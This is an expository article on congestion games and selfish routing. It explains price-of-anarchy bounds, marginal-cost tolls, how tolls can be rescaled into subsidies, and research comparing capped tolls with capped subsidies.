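# Subsidies and tolls for steering selfish users in congestion games

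## What is a congestion game, and why does selfish routing waste time?

A congestion game is a model of many users who share resources, each of which gets slower or otherwise worse to use as more people choose it. Roads are the usual example, and links in a data network are another. *Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007) traces the general concept to a 1973 paper by the economist Robert Rosenthal, though the road version is much older. Everyone picks whatever is quickest for themselves and ignores the delay their choice adds for others, so the total travel time is usually longer than it needs to be.

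Assigning each driver a road would fix this directly. Planners mostly can't do that, but they can change what a road costs to use. A toll discourages people from using a road and a subsidy encourages them to use it, so either can shift traffic toward a better pattern. Most of the research is about tolls. Ferguson, Brown and Marden (2021) compared the two in *The Effectiveness of Subsidies and Tolls in Congestion Games*, partly because so few people had studied subsidies.

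### The model

In a network of roads, a fixed amount of traffic has to get from each origin to its destination. A route is a chain of roads from an origin to its destination. Each road has a latency function ℓ(f), the travel time when an amount f of traffic uses the road. Latency is continuous and never negative, and it never falls as traffic grows. The simplest useful case is an affine latency function, ℓ(f) = af + b, where b is the travel time on the empty road and a is the extra time that each unit of traffic adds.

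A flow specifies how much traffic takes each route. Its total latency is the sum of all users' travel times, or f · ℓ(f) summed over the roads. The optimal flow has the lowest total latency. In a Nash flow, no user can lower their own cost by changing route. Without tolls or subsidies, cost is just travel time, so all the routes in use between two places take equally long and no unused route is quicker. Transport researchers often call this a Wardrop equilibrium. The price of anarchy is the total latency of the worst Nash flow divided by that of the optimal flow. A value of 1 means no waste, and 1.2 means that selfish choices use 20% more travel time than necessary.

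Most of this work uses nonatomic models, in which users are so small and so numerous that no single one noticeably affects the traffic, like one car on a motorway at rush hour. An atomic model has a finite number of users, each of whom adds a noticeable amount of traffic. An atomic game can have several equilibria with different total latencies, and its price of anarchy can be higher than in nonatomic games.

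In the nonatomic model a Nash flow always exists, and all the Nash flows of a given network have the same total latency. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten proved this in 1956, and *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) gives a version of the proof that also helps explain the waste. The proof uses the sum, over all roads, of the area under the latency function from zero to the current traffic. This sum falls whenever a few users switch to a quicker route, and a flow is a Nash flow exactly when the sum is as low as possible. Total latency is instead the sum of f · ℓ(f) over all roads, with all the traffic on a road counted at the current travel time. Selfish users behave as if they were minimising the sum of the areas, while the planner wants to minimise total latency.

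### Pigou's two roads

The standard example comes from the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou, who described it without numbers in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Carts can take either of two roads to the same place. Left alone, they spread out until both roads are equally troublesome. But moving a few carts from one road to the other might greatly help those still on the first and barely slow those on the second. In that case, "a rightly chosen measure of differential taxation" against the first road would improve matters.

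*Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (McDonald, 2013) traces the history of the example. Pigou used the roads to illustrate his claim that competitive industries with diminishing returns produce too much, not to discuss traffic policy. Frank Knight showed in 1924 that the illustration didn't support the claim, and Pigou dropped it from later editions. Transport economists revived the example in the 1950s to analyze road congestion, which it does fit.

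In the modern version, the drivers who make up one unit of traffic each choose between two roads. Road 1 is short but narrow and takes time x when a share x of the traffic uses it. Road 2 is long but wide and always takes time 1.

Road 1 is never slower than road 2, even when everybody is on it, so everybody takes it. Each user then travels for time 1 and total latency is 1. Now suppose that the planner could choose x. Total latency would be

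x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = 1 − x + x²,

which is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. The price of anarchy is 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3.

Nobody travels for longer in the optimal flow than in the Nash flow. The half on road 2 still take time 1, and the half on road 1 now take 1/2. But the even split doesn't last, because anyone on road 2 can halve their travel time by switching to road 1. People keep switching until road 1 takes as long as road 2.

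The waste gets worse if road 1 clogs more abruptly. Roughgarden and Tardos replace its latency x with x^p for a whole number p. All the traffic still takes road 1 in the Nash flow, at total latency 1. The optimal flow puts (p + 1)^(−1/p) of the traffic on road 1, and total latency comes to 1 − p(p + 1)^(−(p+1)/p). Some values:

| p | Share on road 1 in the optimal flow | Lowest total latency | Price of anarchy |
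|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 1.333 |
| 2 | 0.577 | 0.615 | 1.626 |
| 3 | 0.630 | 0.528 | 1.896 |
| 4 | 0.669 | 0.465 | 2.151 |
| 10 | 0.787 | 0.285 | 3.512 |

The ratio grows without limit, roughly like p/ln p. When p is large, road 1 takes almost no time until it is nearly full. A planner can therefore save nearly everyone nearly all of their time by keeping a small share of the traffic off road 1, but selfish users fill it anyway. Roughgarden (2013), in *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy*, calls the few who would have to take the slow road "martyrs".

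### Why two roads are enough for the worst case

Roughgarden and Tardos proved that with affine latency functions, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 in every network, whatever its size or shape. Two parallel roads can already reach this bound, so a large network with many origins and destinations can't waste proportionally more time.

*A Geometric Approach to the Price of Anarchy in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, by Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, gives the shortest proof. Let f be the traffic on a road in the Nash flow and g the traffic on the same road in the optimal flow.

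1. Freeze every road's travel time at its Nash value, ℓ(f). Everyone in the Nash flow is already on a quickest route at these times, so no other flow can do better at them. The sum of f · ℓ(f) over all roads is therefore no larger than the sum of g · ℓ(f).
2. The frozen times are too high for roads that carry less traffic in the optimal flow. On such a road, g · ℓ(f) overstates the true latency g · ℓ(g) by a · g · (f − g). This is largest when g is half of f, where it equals af²/4, and that is at most a quarter of f · ℓ(f). On roads that carry more traffic in the optimal flow there is no overstatement.
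3. Adding up over the roads, Nash total latency is at most optimal total latency plus a quarter of Nash total latency. So the optimum is at least 3/4 of the Nash value, and the ratio is at most 4/3.

The argument treats each road separately and doesn't use the network's layout after the first step. Pigou's network reaches the bound exactly because road 1 takes no time when empty (b = 0), the optimal flow removes exactly half of its traffic, and that traffic moves to a road that doesn't slow down. *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology* (Roughgarden, 2002) extended the result well beyond affine functions. If the permitted latency functions include the constant ones, then under mild conditions two parallel roads are enough to reach the worst possible ratio. The table above gives the worst ratio for polynomials of degree at most p with no negative coefficients.

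Braess's paradox, which the mathematician Dietrich Braess published in 1968, has the same price of anarchy as Pigou's example, 4/3, even though it involves a new road that slows every driver. Two routes each consist of one road with latency x and one with latency 1, in opposite order. One unit of traffic splits evenly between them, and every trip takes 3/2. If a link with zero latency is added between the midpoints, every driver takes the first congestible road, the link and the second congestible road, and every trip takes 2. The optimal flow still takes 3/2, so the price of anarchy is 2/(3/2) = 4/3.

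These bounds are worst cases, and selfish routing seems to waste much less time on real roads. Transport engineers usually model road latency with polynomials of degree 4, following a 1964 convention of the US Bureau of Public Roads, and for these the bound is 2.151. But Correa and colleagues report that the largest ratio in one computational study of realistic networks was only 1.15. Their explanation is that drivers would spend much of their rush-hour travel time even on empty roads, and congestion can't waste that part. They also give a bound that accounts for this. In Los Angeles, the most congested US city in 2005, rush-hour trips took on average 1.75 times as long as the same trips on empty roads. If no single road did worse than that average, which is a generous assumption, their formula would lower the bound from 2.15 to about 1.30. At a ratio of 1.15, a perfect toll or subsidy would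 save about 13% of total travel time, which is worthwhile in a large city but far less than the half that the worst case suggests.

### Tolls, subsidies and the marginal-cost toll

The planner can influence route choices by adding an incentive τ(f) to the cost of a road with latency ℓ(f). Users then choose routes based on the perceived cost ℓ(f) + τ(f). The incentive is a toll if τ is zero or positive, and a subsidy if τ is zero or negative. An incentive mechanism is a rule that assigns a toll or subsidy to each road. Users settle into a Nash flow with respect to perceived cost, but the planner still judges the outcome by total latency.

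What should the toll be? Suppose that f units of traffic are on a road and a little more joins. Total latency on the road, f · ℓ(f), rises at the rate

ℓ(f) + f · ℓ′(f),

where ℓ′ is the slope of the latency function. The first term is the newcomer's own travel time, which the newcomer already takes into account. The second is the delay to everyone else: each of them slows down by ℓ′(f), and there are f of them. A selfish user ignores this second term.

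In an optimal flow, the sum of these rates is the same along every route in use between two places, and no unused route has a lower sum. Otherwise the planner could save time by moving a little traffic to a route with a lower sum. For affine functions and powers like x^p, any flow that meets this condition is optimal. A Nash flow meets the same condition with ℓ(f) in place of ℓ(f) + f · ℓ′(f), so a planner who charges f · ℓ′(f) on every road makes the optimal flow a Nash flow. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten, whom McDonald quotes, described this marginal-cost toll as "the excess of social over private cost" that an additional road user causes.

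In Pigou's network, the latency of road 1 has slope 1, so its toll is x, and the latency of road 2 has slope 0, so it has no toll. Users compare a perceived cost of 2x on road 1 with 1 on road 2, and they stop switching at x = 1/2. Each user of road 1 then pays 1/2, total latency is 3/4, and the price of anarchy is 1. A payment of 1/2 to each user of road 2, instead of the toll, would also split the traffic evenly. If the latency of road 1 is x^p, the toll is p · x^p, which equals p/(p + 1) in the optimal flow, or 0.8 when p = 4.

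In 1924, Knight derived the same toll differently. Suppose a private owner runs road 1 for profit. To keep a share x of the traffic, the owner can charge at most 1 − x, because otherwise people switch to road 2. Revenue is x(1 − x), which peaks at x = 1/2 with a toll of 1/2. Knight took this as evidence that private ownership could make a corrective tax unnecessary. But most congested roads have no such owner, so a planner has to deal with the congestion.

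The planner can post the toll on road 1 as a fixed price of 1/2 or as a rule, "charge x". To set the fixed price, the planner must first work out the optimal flow of the whole network, whereas the rule requires only the road's own latency function. Ferguson and colleagues call mechanisms like this rule network-agnostic.

### What the model assumes

The perfect result for the marginal-cost toll depends on several simplifications. Demand is fixed, so a toll can't make anyone stay at home and a subsidy can't tempt anyone into an extra trip. All users also have the same price sensitivity: they weigh money against time in the same way, so each of them treats a toll of 1/2 like 1/2 of extra travel time.

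The planner is also assumed to know the network, or at least the latency function of every road, and to be free to set incentives of any size. Users are assumed to respond to any difference in cost, however slight. *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (Cheng and Jiang, 2026) shows how much this last assumption can matter, using copies of Pigou's network joined end to end. With ten copies, the planner can send a different tenth of the drivers along road 2 in each copy, so that each driver takes it exactly once. Every driver's route is then only about 1% slower than the quickest one available, but everyone's travel time is 9% lower than in the Nash flow. If drivers overlook a 1% difference, a navigation app could achieve this reduction without tolls or subsidies. In a single copy of Pigou's network, the same tolerance reduces travel time very little.

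Finally, total latency leaves out payments, usually on the reasoning that a toll or subsidy only moves money from one party to another, whereas lost time is gone. As a result, it doesn't show who benefits from a toll. In Pigou's network, the marginal-cost toll cuts total latency from 1 to 3/4 and collects 1/2 per user from half of the traffic, or 1/4 in total. Users of road 1 spend 1/2 in time and 1/2 in money, and users of road 2 spend 1 in time, so each user's perceived cost is 1, the same as before the toll. The whole gain goes to whoever collects the money, and the drivers are better off only if some of it is returned to them.

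## Can a subsidy produce the same traffic as a toll?

A subsidy can produce the same traffic as a toll as long as the amount of traffic is fixed and all users weigh money against time in the same way. This holds in larger networks as well as Pigou's, because users respond only to how their routes rank by perceived cost. A change to the incentives that never alters this ranking can't alter the Nash flows.

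A planner can change the incentives without changing how users rank their routes by multiplying every perceived cost by the same positive number, or by adding the same amount to the perceived cost of every route between two places. Either method can replace tolls with subsidies.

### Rescaling every cost

Ferguson and colleagues prove a lemma about the first method. Let T be any incentive mechanism, which assigns the incentive τ to a road with latency ℓ, and let λ be any number above 0. Define a new mechanism

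T_λ = λT + (λ − 1)ℓ.

According to the lemma, T_λ has the same Nash flows as T in every network, and therefore the same price of anarchy. The proof is short:

1. Under T, the perceived cost of a road is ℓ + τ. Under T_λ, it is ℓ + λτ + (λ − 1)ℓ, which equals λ(ℓ + τ).
2. The perceived cost of a route is the sum over its roads, so it is also λ times what it was before. This holds for every route and every pattern of traffic.
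3. In a Nash flow under T, no user has a cheaper route available. Multiplying all the costs by λ doesn't create one, so the flow is also a Nash flow under T_λ.
4. Dividing by λ leads back from T_λ to T, so T_λ has no extra Nash flows either.

This argument holds for latency functions of any shape, any network layout and any number of origins. The new term (λ − 1)ℓ uses only the road's own latency function, so if T is network-agnostic, T_λ is too. Ferguson and colleagues call mechanisms related in this way nominally equivalent. Such mechanisms produce the same Nash flows when every user has a price sensitivity of 1, meaning that a payment of 1 counts the same as one unit of travel time.

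When λ is below 1, the new term is negative, and a small enough λ turns a toll into a subsidy. If the toll on a road is never more than k times the road's latency, λ = 1/(1 + k) is small enough. But if a road takes no time when empty, no λ turns a fixed toll on it into a subsidy at every level of traffic, because the perceived cost of the empty road would have to fall to zero or below.

In Pigou's network, the marginal-cost toll is x on road 1 and nothing on road 2. With λ = 1/2, the incentive on road 1 becomes x/2 − x/2 = 0, and on road 2 it becomes 0 − 1/2 = −1/2. The toll on road 1 has turned into a subsidy of 1/2 on road 2. Other values of λ give other combinations:

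| λ | Road 1 | Road 2 | Perceived cost of road 1 | Perceived cost of road 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | toll 3x | toll 1 | 4x | 2 |
| 1 | toll x | nothing | 2x | 1 |
| 3/4 | toll x/2 | subsidy 1/4 | 3x/2 | 3/4 |
| 1/2 | nothing | subsidy 1/2 | x | 1/2 |
| 1/4 | subsidy x/2 | subsidy 3/4 | x/2 | 1/4 |

In every row the two perceived costs are equal at x = 1/2, so traffic splits evenly and total latency is 3/4. If the latency of road 1 is x^p instead of x, the toll on road 1 is zero when λ = 1/(p + 1), and the subsidy on road 2 is then p/(p + 1).

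For affine latency functions in general, the marginal-cost toll is af, and λ = 1/2 gives

af/2 − (af + b)/2 = −b/2.

The planner pays each user of a road an amount worth half the time the road takes when empty. Unlike the toll it replaces, this payment doesn't vary with traffic. The road's latency is af + b, where af is caused by congestion and b is fixed. In an optimal flow, users must compare roads by 2af + b, so congestion has to count double relative to the fixed part. A toll achieves this by adding af to the latency. The subsidy instead subtracts b/2, leaving af + b/2, which is half of 2af + b and therefore ranks the roads in the same order.

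Braess's network is a good test because its routes consist of several roads. The two roads with latency 1 each get a subsidy of 1/2. The two congestible roads and the link between them get nothing, since they take no time when empty. When traffic splits evenly between the two original routes, each has a perceived cost of 1/2 + 1 − 1/2 = 1. The route over the link also costs 1/2 + 0 + 1/2 = 1, so nobody gains by switching to it, and if anybody does, it costs more than the other two. Every trip takes 3/2 instead of 2, without the planner closing the link or charging for it.

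Networks with steeper latency functions need a smaller λ. Ferguson and colleagues use λ = 1/3 for a network with two origins in which one road has a quadratic latency, one a linear latency and three a constant latency. Users of the quadratic road then get no incentive, users of the linear road get back a third of its latency, and users of the constant roads get back two thirds. The subsidies cut total latency from 1 to about 0.683, the optimum, which the marginal-cost toll also achieves.

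*Carrots or Sticks?*, an earlier conference paper by Ferguson, Brown and Marden (2019), reports that for polynomial latency functions, the rescaled marginal-cost tolls are the only network-agnostic mechanisms that guarantee a price of anarchy of 1. Any other rule would apparently distort users' choices in at least one network. A planner who wants this guarantee can therefore choose only λ, which sets the mix of charges and payments.

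The lemma describes where traffic settles, not how strongly the incentives push it there. Suppose everybody in Pigou's network starts on road 1. The first driver to switch saves 1 under the toll but only 1/2 under the subsidy. If drivers ignore any saving below 0.1, they stop switching at x = 0.55 under the toll and already at x = 0.6 under the subsidy. If they instead ignore savings below a certain percentage of the perceived cost, the two incentives produce the same traffic, because λ cancels out.

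### Paying everyone the same amount

The second method, a shift, pays every user the same amount whatever route they take, so no route becomes more attractive relative to the others. If road 1 of Pigou's network has a fixed toll of 1/2 and every driver is then paid 1/2, drivers on road 1 break even and those on road 2 gain 1/2, which is the same subsidy that rescaling produced.

Transport researchers have used this idea to leave a road untolled. Bernstein and El Sanhouri (1994), in *Congestion Pricing with an Untolled Alternative*, discuss American toll projects of the time, which left drivers at least one free road, partly to win public acceptance. They point out that only the difference between the tolls affects route choice, so one route between each pair of places can always go untolled. Suppose that two roads have latencies 2x and y + 1, and one unit of traffic divides into x and y.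 In the optimal flow each road carries half, and the marginal-cost tolls are 1 and 1/2. A toll of 1/2 on the first road alone produces the same split, as does a subsidy of 1/2 on the second road alone. They also show that the equivalence ends once the tolls can influence how many people drive.

A planner who can't pay drivers directly has to attach the common payment to particular roads. If all drivers start from the same origin, every route leaves it on exactly one road, so the planner can attach the same payment to each road out of the origin, and every driver collects it once.

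This doesn't always produce a subsidy on every road. In Braess's network, fixed tolls of 1/2 on the two congestible roads lead to the optimal flow. Paying every driver 1 on leaving the origin turns the toll on the first congestible road into a subsidy of 1/2 and puts a subsidy of 1 on the slow road out of the origin. The second congestible road is further along, so it keeps its toll. Even so, no driver pays overall, because drivers on either of the original routes come out 1/2 ahead and drivers who take the link break even.

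The shift also requires knowledge of the network, which rescaling doesn't. Two roads with identical latency functions need different incentives if only one leaves the origin, but a network-agnostic mechanism would have to pay the same amount on both. Drivers on routes with more roads would then collect more money. In Braess's network, drivers paid on every road would receive three payments on the route over the link and only two on the other routes, which favours the route that the planner wants them to avoid.

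The problem is harder still with several origins, because a road out of one origin may also carry drivers who started at another. Those drivers would collect an extra payment only on routes through the first origin. The planner can cancel the extra payment by charging the same amount on the roads into that origin, but has to know which roads those are.

The shift works even if some users care more about money than others. Each user would receive the same payment on any route, so the payment doesn't affect which route they prefer. Rescaling is more fragile because its extra term (λ − 1)ℓ substitutes money for travel time, which is exact only for users who value time at the rate the planner assumes.

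The same approach works when people choose a time of travel instead of a route. *Give or Take?* (Rouwendal, Verhoef and Knockaert, 2010) studies a standard model in which a fixed number of commuters must pass a bottleneck and all want to arrive at the same moment. Without incentives, a queue grows and then shrinks, and commuters either wait in it or arrive too early or too late. A toll that peaks at the preferred arrival time and falls steadily on both sides removes the queue. This halves the total cost, which includes both the waiting and the inconvenience of arriving at the wrong time. The planner can choose any charge for the peak, as long as the toll falls at the same rate on both sides. Everybody pays if the peak charge is high enough. If it is zero, nobody pays, and commuters earn a reward that grows the further they arrive from the preferred time. Halfway between zero and the lowest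 peak charge at which everybody pays, total charges equal total rewards. With a fixed number of commuters, all these versions remove the queue equally well.

### From Pigou's tax to general price schemes

Economists treated the problem as one of charging from the start. *The Transition from Pigou's Ideas on Road Pricing to Their Application* (2020) says that Pigou set out the tax in "a few lines" of a long book. Leading economists, including Knight and Milton Friedman, later took up the idea. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's *Studies in the Economics of Transportation* (1955) extended the subject from two roads to whole networks and also discussed charges.

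A more general view came from Sandholm (2002), in *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing*. Sandholm's planner doesn't know how many people will travel and can't tell individual drivers what to do. The planner can only set a price for each street according to the traffic currently on it. The price is

(f · ℓ′(f) − η · ℓ(f)) / (1 + η),

where the planner chooses η, which can be any number above −1. This is the marginal-cost toll rescaled with λ = 1/(1 + η), so the family of mechanisms is the same one that Ferguson and colleagues later studied. Sandholm describes it in terms of elasticity, f · ℓ′(f)/ℓ(f), which is roughly the percentage by which a street's latency rises when its traffic rises by 1%. Streets with an elasticity above η get a toll and those below it get a subsidy. With η = 0 the price is the marginal-cost toll. An affine latency function never has an elasticity above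 1, so with η = 1 there are no tolls left in an affine network, and the subsidy is b/2 again.

Sandholm also dropped the assumption that drivers start in a Nash flow. They adjust to current delays and prices, and need only do so in a way that routes that currently do well gain users on the whole and people keep switching while anyone can do better. If latency functions don't flatten out too sharply, traffic approaches the optimal flow from any starting point, whatever η is.

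The reason is that selfish users behave as if they were minimising the sum of the areas below the streets' perceived costs. Under these prices, each area is λ · f · ℓ(f), so the sum is λ times total latency. Total latency therefore falls whenever a few drivers switch to a route with a lower perceived cost, whether the prices are subsidies or tolls. Once traffic has settled, the planner can freeze the prices at their current level, and drivers will still return to the optimal flow after a disturbance. The choice of η does, however, greatly affect how much money the planner collects or pays out.

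Maillé and Stier-Moses (2009) believed that their paper, *Eliciting Coordination with Rebates*, was the first formal study of how to compute the best rebates in a congestion game. Earlier work had included rebates only implicitly, as negative taxes. Maillé and Stier-Moses also counted the cost of the rebates against the time saved, instead of judging the outcome by total latency alone.

Subsidies have been neglected partly because economists already favored tolls. Lindsey (2006), in *Do Economists Reach A Conclusion on Road Pricing?*, found that economists strongly agree that authorities should charge for road space as a scarce resource, but disagree widely about how to set the tolls and what to do with the revenue. Rouwendal and colleagues list the usual objections to rewards: a driver who delays others harms them, which calls for a tax; rewards can create perverse incentives and attract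 extra traffic; and governments have to finance them with taxes that do harm elsewhere. They reply that voters often reject tolls, so the realistic alternative to a reward may be no incentive at all.

The equivalence probably discouraged research as well. Those objections don't apply in the basic model, where traffic is fixed and transfers are costless, so anyone who had solved the problem for tolls had also solved it for subsidies. Comparing the two becomes interesting only when an assumption changes. Ferguson and colleagues changed two assumptions by limiting the size of the incentives and letting users differ in how much they care about money.

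## Which does more when the size of each incentive is capped?

If incentives can be of any size, tolls and subsidies can both remove all the waste. A planner may have to keep them small, though, because subsidies cost the operator money and high tolls can make people avoid the network altogether. Ferguson and colleagues therefore compared the best toll with the best subsidy under the same cap. When all drivers weigh money against time the same way, the subsidy always does at least as well as the toll and often does better. But this result depends heavily on how the cap is defined.

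### The cap and the theorem

The cap β limits an incentive to a multiple of the road's latency. On a road with latency ℓ(f), a toll must lie between 0 and β · ℓ(f), and a subsidy between −β · ℓ(f) and 0. If β = 0.25 and a road currently takes 20 minutes, the largest possible toll or subsidy is worth 5 minutes of travel time.

The cap applies at every level of traffic. A fixed toll of 1/2 on road 1 of Pigou's network would break any cap, because that road takes almost no time when it is nearly empty. A toll of x on road 1 needs a cap of 1, while a subsidy of 1/2 on road 2, which always takes time 1, needs a cap of only 1/2.

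The main theorem of Ferguson and colleagues is that under any cap β, the best subsidy never has a higher price of anarchy than the best toll. It holds for all latency functions and network layouts. The proof relies on rescaling, which multiplies every perceived cost by the same λ and leaves the Nash flows unchanged. Their version uses different values of λ for small and large caps, but λ = 1/(1 + β) works for both:

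1. Under a toll capped at β, the perceived cost of a road lies between ℓ and (1 + β)ℓ.
2. Multiplying by 1/(1 + β) moves it to between ℓ/(1 + β) and ℓ.
3. The perceived cost is now never above the latency, so the incentive has become a subsidy. It is at most ℓ − ℓ/(1 + β), which equals β/(1 + β) times ℓ.
4. Since β/(1 + β) is smaller than β, the subsidy respects the cap. Every capped toll therefore has a capped subsidy that produces the same traffic in every network, so the best subsidy can't be worse than the best toll.

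A toll capped at 0.25, for example, becomes a subsidy capped at 0.2, which leaves part of the 0.25 cap unused. Conversely, a subsidy capped at β below 1 becomes a toll capped at β/(1 − β). A subsidy cap of 0.25 is equivalent to a toll cap of 1/3, and a subsidy cap of 0.9 to a toll cap of 9. In effect, the theorem compares the best toll under one cap with the best toll under a looser cap.

Ferguson and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the best subsidy to be strictly better than the best toll: every best subsidy must reach the cap on some road with nonzero travel time. Rescaling a capped toll gives a subsidy of at most β/(1 + β), which is below the cap. If the best toll did as well as the best subsidy, rescaling it would therefore produce a best subsidy that never reaches the cap, which contradicts the condition.

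### Affine latency functions

For affine latency functions, Ferguson and colleagues worked out the best capped incentives exactly. They show that a network-agnostic planner need only consider tolls of the form k₁af + k₂b, with k₁ and k₂ between 0 and β. Drivers then perceive a cost of

(1 + k₁)af + (1 + k₂)b,

and only the ratio of the two weights affects their choice of route. In an optimal flow congestion has to count double, so the planner wants this ratio to be 2, or as close to 2 as the cap allows. Charging for the fixed part b would only lower the ratio. The best toll is therefore βaf, which gives a ratio of 1 + β and reaches 2 when β = 1.

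For β up to 1/2, the best subsidy is βb. It lowers the weight on the fixed part to 1 − β, so the ratio is 1/(1 − β), which reaches 2 at β = 1/2. For larger caps, the best toll remains af and the best subsidy remains b/2.

For β below 1, the price of anarchy under the best toll is

4/(3 + 2β − β²).

When β is below 1/2, the same formula applies under the best subsidy, with β replaced by β/(1 − β). The formula then simplifies to 4(1 − β)²/(3 − 4β).

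| Cap β | Toll cap that would match the subsidy | Price of anarchy, best toll | Price of anarchy, best subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.111 | 1.254 | 1.246 |
| 0.25 | 0.333 | 1.164 | 1.125 |
| 0.4 | 0.667 | 1.099 | 1.029 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.067 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.016 | 1 |

With a small cap, it hardly matters which incentive the planner uses. The gap is roughly 0.9β² when β is small and peaks at about 0.073 near β = 0.45, so choosing the subsidy improves the guarantee by at most about 7% of the optimal travel time. The last row also shows that the condition for a strict advantage isn't necessary. At β = 0.75 the best subsidy, b/2, stays below the cap, yet the best toll still does worse.

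The toll formula comes from research on altruistic drivers. A driver who cares about a share β of the delay they cause to others behaves exactly as if they paid a toll of βaf. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis (2008) reached the same formula in *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games* by asking how good traffic can be when drivers accept any route that is at most 1 + ε times as slow as the best alternative. Their proof also works for the toll, with β in place of ε. Let f again be the traffic on a road in the Nash flow and g the traffic on it in the optimal flow.

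1. At the perceived costs of the Nash flow, no other flow is cheaper. Dividing these costs by 1 + β, the sum of af² + bf/(1 + β) over all roads is at most the sum of afg + bg/(1 + β).
2. The product fg is never more than (1 + β)f²/4 + g²/(1 + β), because the difference between the two is a square. Substituting this and collecting the f² terms, the sum of (3 − β)af²/4 + bf/(1 + β) is at most the optimal total latency divided by 1 + β.
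3. Since 1/(1 + β) is at least (3 − β)/4, the left-hand side is at least (3 − β)/4 times the total latency of the Nash flow. The price of anarchy is therefore at most 4/((3 − β)(1 + β)), which is the toll formula with its denominator factored.

Christodoulou and colleagues also give a network that reaches the bound. Road 1 has latency x, and road 2 has constant latency 1 + β. A toll capped at β can raise the perceived cost of road 1 to at most (1 + β)x, which is below 1 + β until everybody is on that road. All drivers therefore take road 1, and total latency is 1. In the optimal flow, a fraction (1 + β)/2 of the drivers take road 1, and total latency is (1 + β)(3 − β)/4.

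No permitted toll moves anyone here, even if the planner knows the network. So although Ferguson and colleagues state the formula for network-agnostic tolls, a network-aware toll with the same cap can't guarantee anything better. When β = 0.25, the roads have latencies x and 1.25, and the price of anarchy stays at 1.164 under any permitted toll. A subsidy of a quarter of road 2's latency lowers the perceived cost of that road to about 0.94, which attracts a sixteenth of the traffic and reduces the ratio to 1.114.

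### Steeper roads

The difference can be much larger on roads that clog abruptly. When the two roads have latencies x^p and 1, a toll on road 1 must equal p times that road's latency to produce the optimal flow, so the cap must be at least p. The equivalent subsidy on road 2 needs a cap of only p/(p + 1), which is always below 1.

The table gives these caps and, for a cap of 1/2, the price of anarchy in this network under the best toll and the best subsidy.

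| p | Cap needed for full efficiency, toll | Cap needed for full efficiency, subsidy | Price of anarchy at β = 1/2, toll | Price of anarchy at β = 1/2, subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.037 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.667 | 1.183 | 1.051 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.503 | 1.246 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.909 | 2.388 | 1.874 |

In one network with p = 4, the degree that transport engineers usually assume, a cap of 1/2 leaves about 50% waste with tolls and 25% with subsidies. In their earlier conference paper, Ferguson and colleagues left open which incentives are best across all polynomial networks when the cap is below p/(p + 1), but they conjectured that the best ones reach the cap. If so, subsidies would be strictly better across those networks too.

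In *On the Efficiency of Restricted Tolls in Non-atomic Network Routing Games*, Bonifaci, Salek and Schäfer (2010) also found that limits matter most on steep roads, meaning those with high-degree latency functions. They showed that when each road has its own maximum toll, tolls can still reduce the price of anarchy significantly, provided that the limits on steep roads aren't too severe.

### What does the cap measure?

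With p = 4, the optimal flow requires a payment of 0.8 per driver, whether drivers on road 1 pay it as a toll or drivers on road 2 receive it as a subsidy. The caps needed for full efficiency, 4 for the toll and 0.8 for the subsidy, differ only because each is a multiple of the road's latency, which is 0.2 on road 1 and 1 on road 2.

The advantage of subsidies in the theorem comes entirely from measuring each incentive as a fraction of its road's latency. A toll that raises one road's cost by a fraction β multiplies the ratio of that cost to another road's by 1 + β, while a subsidy that cuts the other road's cost by β multiplies the ratio by 1/(1 − β), which is larger. With β = 1/2, the factors are 1.5 and 2.

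The result reverses if the cap limits each incentive to a share β of the perceived cost, which includes the payment, instead of a share of the latency alone. A toll could then multiply a road's cost by up to 1/(1 − β), while a subsidy could divide it by at most 1 + β. Tolls would have exactly the advantage that subsidies have under the original cap. Neither base seems fairer than the other.

Ferguson and colleagues give several reasons for tying the cap to latency. Such a cap works for both network-aware and network-agnostic mechanisms, allows larger incentives where delays are larger, avoids trivial results from arbitrarily long delays, and keeps total payments within β times total latency. These are good reasons to use latency, but they don't show that the same β limits tolls and subsidies equally strictly.

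They also note that the cap resembles the model in Kleer and Schäfer's *Path Deviations Outperform Approximate Stability in Heterogeneous Congestion Games* (2017), where a factor such as risk aversion can raise a route's perceived cost by at most β times its latency. Kleer and Schäfer prove that if all drivers react alike, these increases can produce exactly the flows in which no route in use takes more than 1 + β times as long as another. The cap therefore limits how much slower a route drivers can be persuaded to take. With a cap of 0.25, a toll can get them to accept a route that is 25% slower than an alternative, and a subsidy can get them to accept one that is 33% slower.

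This extra leverage also makes mistakes more harmful. For networks built only by joining roads side by side or end to end, Kleer and Schäfer show that such additions can increase total latency by a factor of up to 1 + β compared with the ordinary Nash flow. Badly chosen tolls can do the same damage, and it follows by rescaling that badly chosen subsidies can increase total latency by a factor of up to 1/(1 − β). Suppose one road always takes 1 and another always takes 2. A subsidy of half the latency on the slow road makes drivers indifferent between the two, so in the worst Nash flow everyone takes the slow road and total latency doubles. A toll of half the latency on the fast road would leave the slow road unused.

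### Limits in money

Real tolls are often capped at an amount of money. *Toll Caps in Privatized Road Networks* (Harks, Schröder and Vermeulen, 2018) studies a single maximum toll for several competing private roads, and says that different caps for different roads are often not allowed in practice. A cap proportional to latency would differ from road to road and also change with the traffic. The paper mentions large toll increases by the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey in 2012, after which a bill in Congress proposed to let the Secretary of Transportation regulate tolls on many bridges.

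A cap on tolls can reduce total latency when road owners set the tolls for profit. Two roads with latencies x and 10x, for example, need no tolls, because selfish drivers already split optimally between them. Competing owners would charge 7 and 4, which pushes too many drivers onto the second road and raises total latency to 1.9 times the optimum. Harks and colleagues prove that on two roads with affine latencies, the best uniform cap keeps total latency to at most 8/7 of the optimum.

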